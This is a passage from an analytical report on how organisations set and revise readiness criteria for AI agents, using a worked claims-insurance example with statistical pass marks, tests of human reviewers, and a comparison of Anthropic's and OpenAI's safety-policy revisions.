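Vasquez and colleagues also take the lowest score, but they treat missing information as neutral. This is reasonable for classifying projects from written descriptions. An organisation deciding whether to deploy should instead count missing information as a gap. If nobody has recorded whether the agent can read handwritten receipts, the insurer should assume that it can't.

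### How deployers decide now

Most deployers seem to manage without levels or pass marks. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025).

Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied instead on feedback, monitoring and comparisons of how versions performed with live users. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, and only 39% had compared the agent with the staff or software it might replace. An insurance case from the interviews shows why checking is hard. The team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team learned of some errors only later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

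The teams restricted the agents instead. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served only the organisation's own employees. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Others had to pass automatic checks in a sealed environment before their changes took effect.

The percentages are rough because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, only 31 answered the question about checking, and the models of 2025 are out of date. Restricting an agent at first is sensible, because the agent can do less harm while its owner learns how reliable it is. But this approach has no pass mark for loosening the restrictions, so that decision may depend on who is most impatient.

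Official guidance helps with parts of this. NIST addresses its draft practices for automated benchmarks to deployers as well as developers, and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. In December 2026, NIST (2026) also asked for comments on a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", the successor to its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 framework sets out how to govern, map, measure and manage risks but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so an insurer that followed it would still have to choose its own pass mark.

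### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion has seven parts. For step 3, settling under a limit, the insurer might write:

| Part | The insurer's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent correctly settles phone and bicycle claims of up to $500 |
| Test population | A random sample of such claims from the past three months, none of which the team used to build or adjust the agent |
| Pass mark | Fewer than 1% wrong |
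| Confidence required | 95%, with the number of test claims fixed in advance |
| Safeguards assumed | A handler reviews every refusal, the agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day, and any customer can ask for a person |
| Decision-maker | The head of claims, who can switch the agent off |
| Condition for withdrawal | Return to step 2 if a monthly audit of 300 settlements finds seven or more wrong, or at once if the agent pays above its limit |

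The insurer needs to define "correctly". Past settlements are an unreliable standard because handlers make mistakes too. The insurer could ask two experienced handlers to settle each test claim separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and have a third resolve any disagreement. It could then count the agent's answer as wrong if the agent pays a claim it should refuse, refuses one it should pay, or differs from the handlers' settlement by more than $20.

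The 1% pass mark is a matter of judgement. If handlers now get 2% wrong, the insurer might accept 1% as a clear improvement, but on 24,000 claims a year it would still mean up to 240 wrong settlements. A $25 error and a $500 error also count equally towards the percentage. Where some failures are much worse than others, Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate limit on severe losses. The insurer could set one for valid claims that the agent refuses, especially if it later lets the agent refuse claims without review.

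The criterion should include the safeguards because the result holds only while they work. The safeguards also have to match the harm they are meant to prevent. A $500 limit on payments would not protect a customer with an $1,800 claim if the agent could refuse the claim outright, so the insurer applies the limit to the sum claimed and sends refusals to a handler. The daily cap is there because someone who finds a way to fool the agent may use it many times in one day.

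The decision-maker must have the understanding and authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "tracing" test, which an organisation passes if it can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who signs the form but neither understands the agent nor can change it doesn't meet this requirement. It also helps if someone outside the project team makes the decision, because the team wants to see its agent in use.

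The withdrawal condition, seven or more errors in a monthly audit of 300 claims, will sometimes be met by chance. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, this will happen in about one month in thirty. If the rate has risen to 3%, the audit will catch it in about four months out of five. Withdrawal moves the agent down one step rather than scrapping it, which works only if the insurer still has enough handlers to approve the agent's drafts.

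### How many claims to test

Suppose the agent's true error rate is exactly 1%, so it should fail. The chance that it nonetheless gets through *n* test claims without an error is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The insurer wants that chance to be 5% or less:

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 299. So if the agent makes no errors in about 300 independent, representative trials, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with an error rate at or above the ceiling would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed is about three divided by the ceiling, so a ceiling of 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 claims.

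A single error raises the number by more than half.

| Errors allowed | Claims to test | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The two right-hand columns show that good agents often fail a small test. An agent with half the permitted error rate would fail the 299-claim test more than three times in four. The insurer can reduce this problem by running a larger test, but that takes more staff time. If two handlers each spend 15 minutes on a claim, 628 claims take 314 hours, or about two months of one person's time.

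The insurer must choose the row before it starts. If it begins with 299 claims and extends the test to 473 when it finds one error, an agent with a true error rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A further extension to 628 claims raises it to about 9%. An insurer could do this in good faith, since each extension looks like extra diligence.

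Chatrath and colleagues have a similar rule against adjusting a system to fit its test. They choose the settings on one set of cases, freeze them, and test on another. If the system fails, they report that it did not qualify or that the evidence was insufficient. If they change anything after seeing the results, they must test again on new cases. The "insufficient evidence" verdict is useful because some results are inconclusive. For example, one error in 299 claims doesn't establish whether an agent's error rate is above or below 1%.

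#### When the trials do not count

These numbers hold only if the test claims resemble the claims the agent will settle. Suppose 80% of the insurer's small claims are for phones and bicycles, which the agent gets wrong 0.1% of the time, and 20% are for water damage, which it gets wrong 6% of the time. Its overall error rate is 1.28%, so it should fail. If the testers use only phone and bicycle claims, perhaps because those files are tidier, the agent has a 74% chance of making no errors in 299 trials, compared with 2% on a representative sample.

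Testing the AI on ten thousand more bicycle claims would not show how it handles a claim for a leaking washing machine. The insurer can either test a proper mixture of claims or limit the permission to phone and bicycle claims, as its criterion does. NIST has tested statistical models that estimate how well an AI would do beyond the particular questions in a benchmark, and how uncertain that estimate is. These models can get more information from each answer, but they can't show how the AI would do on kinds of claim that the testers left out.

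The trials also have to be independent. Running the agent ten times on the same 30 claims produces 300 results but at most 30 independent trials. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues group repeated runs of the same case, as well as cases that share a patient, customer or site. If a hundred of the insurer's claims come from one hailstorm, the agent's results on them are likely to be correlated, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent claims.

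### Moving up a step

Each step can produce the evidence for the next, but only if the insurer sets it up to do so. The approval rate from step 2 is almost useless as evidence for step 3, because a draft counts as correct even when a handler overlooks a mistake and approves it. If handlers approved 99.5% of the agent's drafts, its error rate could still be well above 0.5%, and less careful checking would make the agent look more accurate.

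A shadow test avoids this. The agent processes live claims in the background, but nobody acts on its answers, and handlers settle the same claims without seeing those answers. Lavin and colleagues place shadow tests at Level 8, along with "canary" tests, in which a new system first handles a small share of the real work. The insurer could run a shadow test during step 1 or 2 and then let the agent settle one eligible claim in twenty.

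The standard should be stricter the more the system is allowed to do. At step 1, the insurer mainly needs to know whether suggestions save time without misleading handlers. At step 4, the sums are up to four times as large as at step 3 and more mistakes will go unnoticed, so the insurer might lower the ceiling on the error rate to 0.5%, which requires 598 claims without an error. It may also decide never to take step 4, because if the largest claims are few and handlers settle them quickly, the saving might not cover the cost of the test.

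### When staff approve whatever the agent proposes

The safeguard in step 2 is that a person approves every settlement. The standard objection is that people stop checking. A handler who has seen 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and usually has a queue of others waiting.

A good deal of evidence supports this tendency, called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following bad advice from missing problems that the system didn't flag. Experts are evidently susceptible too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

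Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though some of the explanations contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. For the insurer, a link to the clause that excludes bicycles left unlocked would probably help more than a paragraph on why the agent flagged the claim as doubtful.

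People can also end up ignoring a system. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an organisation can't learn from published studies how good its own checkers are. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people overseeing an AI that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", found that giving them useful help is far from simple.

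#### Testing the human check

The insurer can treat the handlers' approval as one more safeguard and set a pass mark for it. Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts are wrong, and the insurer allows errors in no more than 1% of final settlements. The handlers then have to catch at least 80% of the wrong drafts. Chatrath and colleagues calculate a similar figure, the weakest human review that would still let a system qualify. Stating this figure replaces "a person checks everything" with a requirement the insurer can test.

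To test how often handlers catch wrong drafts, the insurer plants some in the normal queue and, if a handler approves one, stops it before any money is paid. If handlers catch 14 out of 14, the insurer can be 95% confident that they catch more than 80%. If they miss one, the insurer needs 22 planted drafts in total for the same confidence, and if they miss two, it needs 30. This test needs far fewer cases than testing the agent, because the threshold is 80% rather than 99%.

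The same warnings about samples apply to the planted mistakes. They should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because an obvious error, such as a bicycle valued at $40,000, wouldn't test how carefully handlers check. They should reach different handlers at different times, including late on Friday. Handlers should know that the insurer plants mistakes but not when. The insurer should also count how many correct drafts handlers reject, because otherwise a handler who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

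An organisation can detect a failing check from ordinary records, without using planted drafts. If an independent audit finds that 5% of drafts are wrong and handlers change only 1%, the handlers are missing at least four out of five wrong drafts.

If the handlers fail, the insurer can change how they work. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Having handlers decide first on every claim would lose most of the time saved, but the insurer could require it for a random one in ten. That would keep handlers in practice and produce independent answers to compare with the agent's.

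Training matters as well. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a separate check on users' readiness, including whether they know the system's limits and how it fails, much as pilots are certified on a new aircraft. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A claims handler who made the same mistake could leave a claim waiting for weeks, expecting the agent to finish it while the agent waited for the handler.

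A human check can also make results worse. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the doctor and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Suppose the insurer's agent improves until 0.5% of its drafts are wrong. If handlers catch half of those mistakes but introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts, about 1.25% of settlements will be wrong, which is more than twice the agent's error rate and above the insurer's ceiling.

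## How to revise criteria as capabilities change

Readiness criteria go out of date. The insurer's claims agent may run on a rented model that its vendor replaces next spring, and last year's test results would then describe a product no longer in use. Anyone who writes criteria therefore needs rules for changing them, and those rules must help outsiders distinguish honest corrections from changes made for convenience.

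### Three reasons to revise

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks likely fractures on X-rays. The hospital approved the software on the condition that it missed fewer than 5% of the fractures in a fixed set of old X-rays.

If the maker retrains the system, the hospital needs to repeat the same test with the same pass mark. The staff who run the test can approve the new version if it passes, since the standard hasn't changed.

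The test may stop distinguishing better products from worse ones, perhaps because every product on the market now finds every fracture in the set, or because the films have leaked into the makers' training data. Before replacing the test, the hospital needs evidence of this, such as two products that get the same score but perform very differently on the wards. Somebody who understands testing and has no stake in any of the products should approve the replacement.

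Or the hospital may change its mind about how much risk to accept. It might decide that missing 8% is tolerable because a radiologist reads every film anyway. That is a judgement about who gets hurt and what they get in return, so it can't be settled by a test score. The people responsible for the patients' safety should make it, and they should be at least as senior as those who set the first limit.

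An organization can easily pass off a new view of risk as a repair to its test. When a hospital says its test was too strict, it may mean that the test failed products that work well on the wards, which it can check, or that it wants to buy a product that failed. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 changed both its testing methods and its view of which abilities call for stricter safeguards. A company that changes both should give the reason for each change, so that readers know what evidence to ask for.

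### When to test again

Anthropic's first policy required the company to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, even during training. It also had to repeat them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The three-month rule matters more now that developers such as OpenAI can sometimes improve a model without a major training run.

Giving the system a new tool should be enough to trigger a test, since a tool can add abilities without retraining. Elapsed time also matters, even if the system stays the same, because attackers learn new tricks and staff come to trust the system more.

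Triggers need careful wording. In 2024 Anthropic moved to a six-month interval and said it would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from that October about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a critic pointed out that a routine check after five and a half months would find nothing due, and the next might come two months later. The critic accepted that Anthropic meant six months at most, but objected that such wording makes it hard for outsiders to say what the company has committed to.

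Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis, in addition to its regular Risk Reports, when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The company must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a slow determination delays the analysis.

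All these triggers rely on somebody noticing them, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention. If the hospital's approval lapses after six months unless somebody renews it, the software goes out of use when people forget about it. That could be disruptive, so the lapse might instead restrict how the software is used, for example by requiring a radiologist to read each film before seeing the software's marks. Anthropic's policy sets dates for its reports, but a late report does not take a model out of use.

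### How large a buffer

A company that starts to act only when a model reaches the dangerous level will act too late, because testing takes time. If the growth rate is known, it can work out how much earlier to start. Let *D* be the dangerous level, *T* the time between taking a measurement and acting on it, and *d* the time in which the measured ability doubles. The company should act at:

*A* = *D* / 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>

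If the ability doubles every four months and the evaluation takes three months, the ability grows by a factor of 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7, during the evaluation. The company should therefore act when the ability reaches about 60% of the dangerous level.

METR estimated that the task lengths of the best models doubled every 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The last row below shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

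| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month evaluation | Level at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 129 days | 1.6-fold | 61% |
| 104 days | 1.8-fold | 55% |
| 65 days | 2.6-fold | 38% |

*T* should also include the wait between tests, because a company that tests every six months may measure a model just before it reaches the action level and not test it again for half a year. Adding the three-month evaluation makes *T* nine months. The ability grows 4.3-fold in that time at the central rate, so the company should act at 23% of the dangerous level. Testing every three months would raise the action level to 38%. Any time needed to build safeguards also adds to *T*, which is a good reason to build them early.

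(A finished model doesn't get more capable while testers examine it. The growth comes from better prompts and tools, and from the next model, which may be in use by the time the results are ready.)

This calculation needs a measure on which ratios mean something. Sixty per cent of a 40-hour task is 24 hours, but 60% of a dangerous score on a multiple-choice exam means very little. It also assumes a steady trend, and there are several ways for that to fail:

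- Progress can speed up, as METR estimated that it recently had at Anthropic.
- Ability can arrive in one large step. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's estimate rose 2.4-fold where the trend predicts 1.5. Some of that may be measurement error, but a company can't know this at the time.
- The test can run out. With METR's measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a company that planned to act at 24 hours might not be able to tell when it got there.
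- The measured ability may not be the dangerous one. A trend in software tasks doesn't show how fast models are getting better at biology.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect results, because it could not confidently predict the right buffer. That uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure, and an informal estimate can also account for a new training method, which a fixed multiple can't. But readers can check and dispute a published multiple, so a company would do better to publish its rough calculation, treat the result as a minimum, and use judgement only to increase the buffer.

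### Replacing a test

When a test saturates, its replacement will usually be harder, and the old pass mark won't mean the same thing. Suppose a developer investigates any model that scores at least 70% on a biology test. It writes a harder test and runs both on five models, with these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 6% |
| B | 59% | 14% |
| C | 72% | 25% |
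| D | 94% | 51% |
| E | 98% | 66% |

Models C, D and E crossed the threshold on the old test. If the developer keeps the 70% figure for the new test, none of the five models crosses it, so the rule is much looser even though its wording hasn't changed. Interpolating between B and C puts the equivalent threshold on the new test at about 23%. This calculation requires models on both sides of the old threshold, so the developer should keep older models available for testing. If the two tests rank the models differently, they are measuring different things, and no single conversion between them will be right.

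A policy should also distinguish each threshold from the current test for it. Anthropic's first policy set one threshold at success on more than half of a class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and gave a handful of examples. Anthropic later replaced those examples in its tests without amending the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of wrongly describing a threshold as a mere warning sign, but withdrew the charge after another reader concluded from the text that the tasks were only illustrations. The same reader doubted that five tasks made a good warning test. A model that can do half of all such tasks will pass two or fewer out of five half the time.

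Anthropic has since stopped naming its tests in advance, because its most accurate ones change too often for the board to approve each one. This avoids disputes about wording, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed test whose results they can compare from year to year. Running the old and new tests together for a while would make some comparison possible again.

### Approving changes before they happen

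The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way for the makers of AI medical devices to settle many revisions in advance. Normally a maker that significantly changes an authorised device has to submit it for review again, which is a poor fit for software that improves each time somebody retrains it. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for a different approach in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A maker can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, with three parts:

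- A description of the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the fracture software on films from a new brand of scanner.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

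If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes by that method without a new submission. The plan doesn't cover a retrained version that fails the protocol's tests, or a new purpose, such as finding tumours as well as fractures.

This approach is attractive because the maker has to set its pass marks before it has a new version to sell, and somebody else approves them. But it depends on the device having a defined purpose, so that the maker can list the likely changes and what could go wrong with each. A developer of a general-purpose model can't list what its next model will be able to do. Unexpected abilities also call for a new review, so a new model shouldn't qualify for advance approval.

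A developer might get advance approval for smaller changes, such as updating its filters or lightly retraining a released model, as long as scores on tests of dangerous abilities stay within a set margin and the filters still stop a fixed set of attacks. Someone outside the company would have to approve the plan, because otherwise the developer would be giving itself permission.

The approach is better suited to organisations that deploy AI, because they have one job in mind. A hospital or an insurer could write a plan for routine updates and require its vendor to give notice before replacing a model and to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

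### What two companies have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly revised their policies, and their revisions show that it can be hard to tell whether a rule became stricter.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research and new internal reports; drops fixed tests, the sixfold buffer and the three-month interval | Mixed, mostly looser |
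| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to hold models back until safeguards are ready; adds public Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
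| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Explains that its research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Clarified, at the higher bar |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; lets fewer staff see the full Risk Report; requires public notice of redactions | Mixed |
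| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | First version, with four grades | – |
| OpenAI, second version | 15 April 2025 | Keeps two thresholds; adds Safeguards Reports; moves persuasion elsewhere; allows looser safeguards if a competitor is careless | Mixed |

The revision that OpenAI announced during the Astra episode is apparently still pending.

Anthropic last updated its policy's web page on 2 December 2026, but the page still lists version 3.4 as the current one. Updates to the page often concern something other than a new version. In March, for instance, Anthropic published new rules there on how staff can report violations.

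Some labels in the last column are debatable, such as the one for Version 3.3. Before the change, Anthropic (2026) described the danger in its Roadmap as AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, which makes it stricter. But the AI must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, which is probably harder than giving significant help.

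People disagreed in the same way about version 2.0. A member of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, called it weaker and vaguer than its predecessor. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared the two versions item by item and found that the threshold for AI research was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker, but that the security standard was not weaker. It agreed that version 2.0 was vaguer, but said the old version had not been very precise either.

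A threshold can also move when its wording barely changes. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective computing power normally grew about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant roughly a thousandfold increase. In its current policy, the figure for two years of progress in one is 81-fold. That is only an example, but anyone who sets a threshold relative to "normal" progress should publish their estimate of normal progress and treat a new estimate as a revision of the threshold.

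### Learning or moving the goalposts

Four practices help outsiders tell the two apart. The company publishes its reasons before it has the results that the new rule will apply to. It releases a marked-up copy that shows every change. Someone who doesn't profit from a launch approves any loosening of the criteria. For a while, the company scores its models against both the old and the new criteria.

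Timing is the most revealing of these. Anthropic published version 2.2 eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it seven months earlier, when it last rewrote the standard. Anthropic also didn't state in its changelog whether its security would have met the old wording. One sentence on that would have shown readers how much the change mattered.

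The July 2026 change looks better. Anthropic decided that AI merely making up for a slowdown from other causes would not meet its research threshold, because progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating. This made the threshold harder to cross about a month before Anthropic had to apply it in a Risk Report. But Anthropic explained the problem and published a marked-up copy. In November it announced that it had met the threshold anyway, so the narrower wording did not help it avoid an awkward finding.

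When a developer misses a deadline and then relaxes it, the size of the miss matters. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay, which it said had allowed better testing, and in the same update extended the interval to six months. Few people would object to that explanation for a three-day delay, but it would have sounded like an excuse if the tests had been three months late.

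#### Keeping the old wording

As of mid-2026, Anthropic listed marked-up copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers therefore had to compare the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, with the earlier versions themselves. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but a table could list each old commitment beside its replacement, or note that it has none. For version 3.0, the table would have had to include the commitment at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

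The company does better with its safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old text of each goal with its target date and the reason for any change, so a reader can compare what Anthropic promised with what it did:

- It reported meeting its goal of outdoing the outsiders it pays to attack its filters, nearly three months before the target date. Its automated system matched or beat their best entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered only the biological weapons filters.
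- Ten days before a security study was due, it moved the deadline from May to September, saying that the staff would do more good on other security work. It later reported that it had broadly achieved the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls that the goal included.
- It retired a goal on checking its models against their published principles 18 days after the target date. It had attacked its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped a routine check of training data that had found nothing new.

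Moving the deadline is consistent with Anthropic's aim of not lowering goals merely because it can't meet them, if the other work was more valuable. Retiring the goal is harder to judge, because part of it was unmet and Anthropic has not yet replaced it. Readers know about the shortfall only because of the archive.

#### Who approves a looser rule

Anthropic has relaxed the conditions for loosening its policy. In the 2023 version, it expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The current version has no such conditions, only a procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it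 after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand.

The same two people propose changes and approve Risk Reports, so they may ask for a different rule just when the current one is hard to meet. The board is a real check, but it also has duties to investors who would like the next model released. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over any loosening of the rules. This would be a fairly small step, since the Trust can already veto the choice of outside reviewers.

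### Is this too slow?

One objection is that AI improves faster than committees can revise their criteria. If abilities double every 129 days, a company that spends two months running old and new tests together and another month getting approval will finish with a rule for models it has already replaced. An outdated rule can also do harm, for example by blocking people who are trying to fix a security flaw.

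Most of this delay is needed only when loosening a rule. A company can tighten a rule the same day and explain afterwards, since the worst likely result is some lost business. The stricter rule stays in force while the company waits for permission to loosen it. If that rule is doing real damage, the company can grant a narrow exemption that expires in a month unless someone independent renews it.

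The existing procedure requires board approval and a changelog, but it hasn't stopped Anthropic from revising its policy quickly. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Giving the Trust a veto and requiring a few weeks' notice would have slowed some of these revisions, but not the ones that only tightened or clarified a rule.

Leading developers can also delay their work when they think it matters. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company put off training to improve security and alignment, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), rejects a general pause but argues that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". A company that can delay training by at least six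 weeks can probably also wait two weeks for an independent reviewer to read a proposal to weaken its rules.

The objection is stronger when a competitor is close behind and follows no such procedure. A regulator could deal with that by requiring the same notice from everyone.
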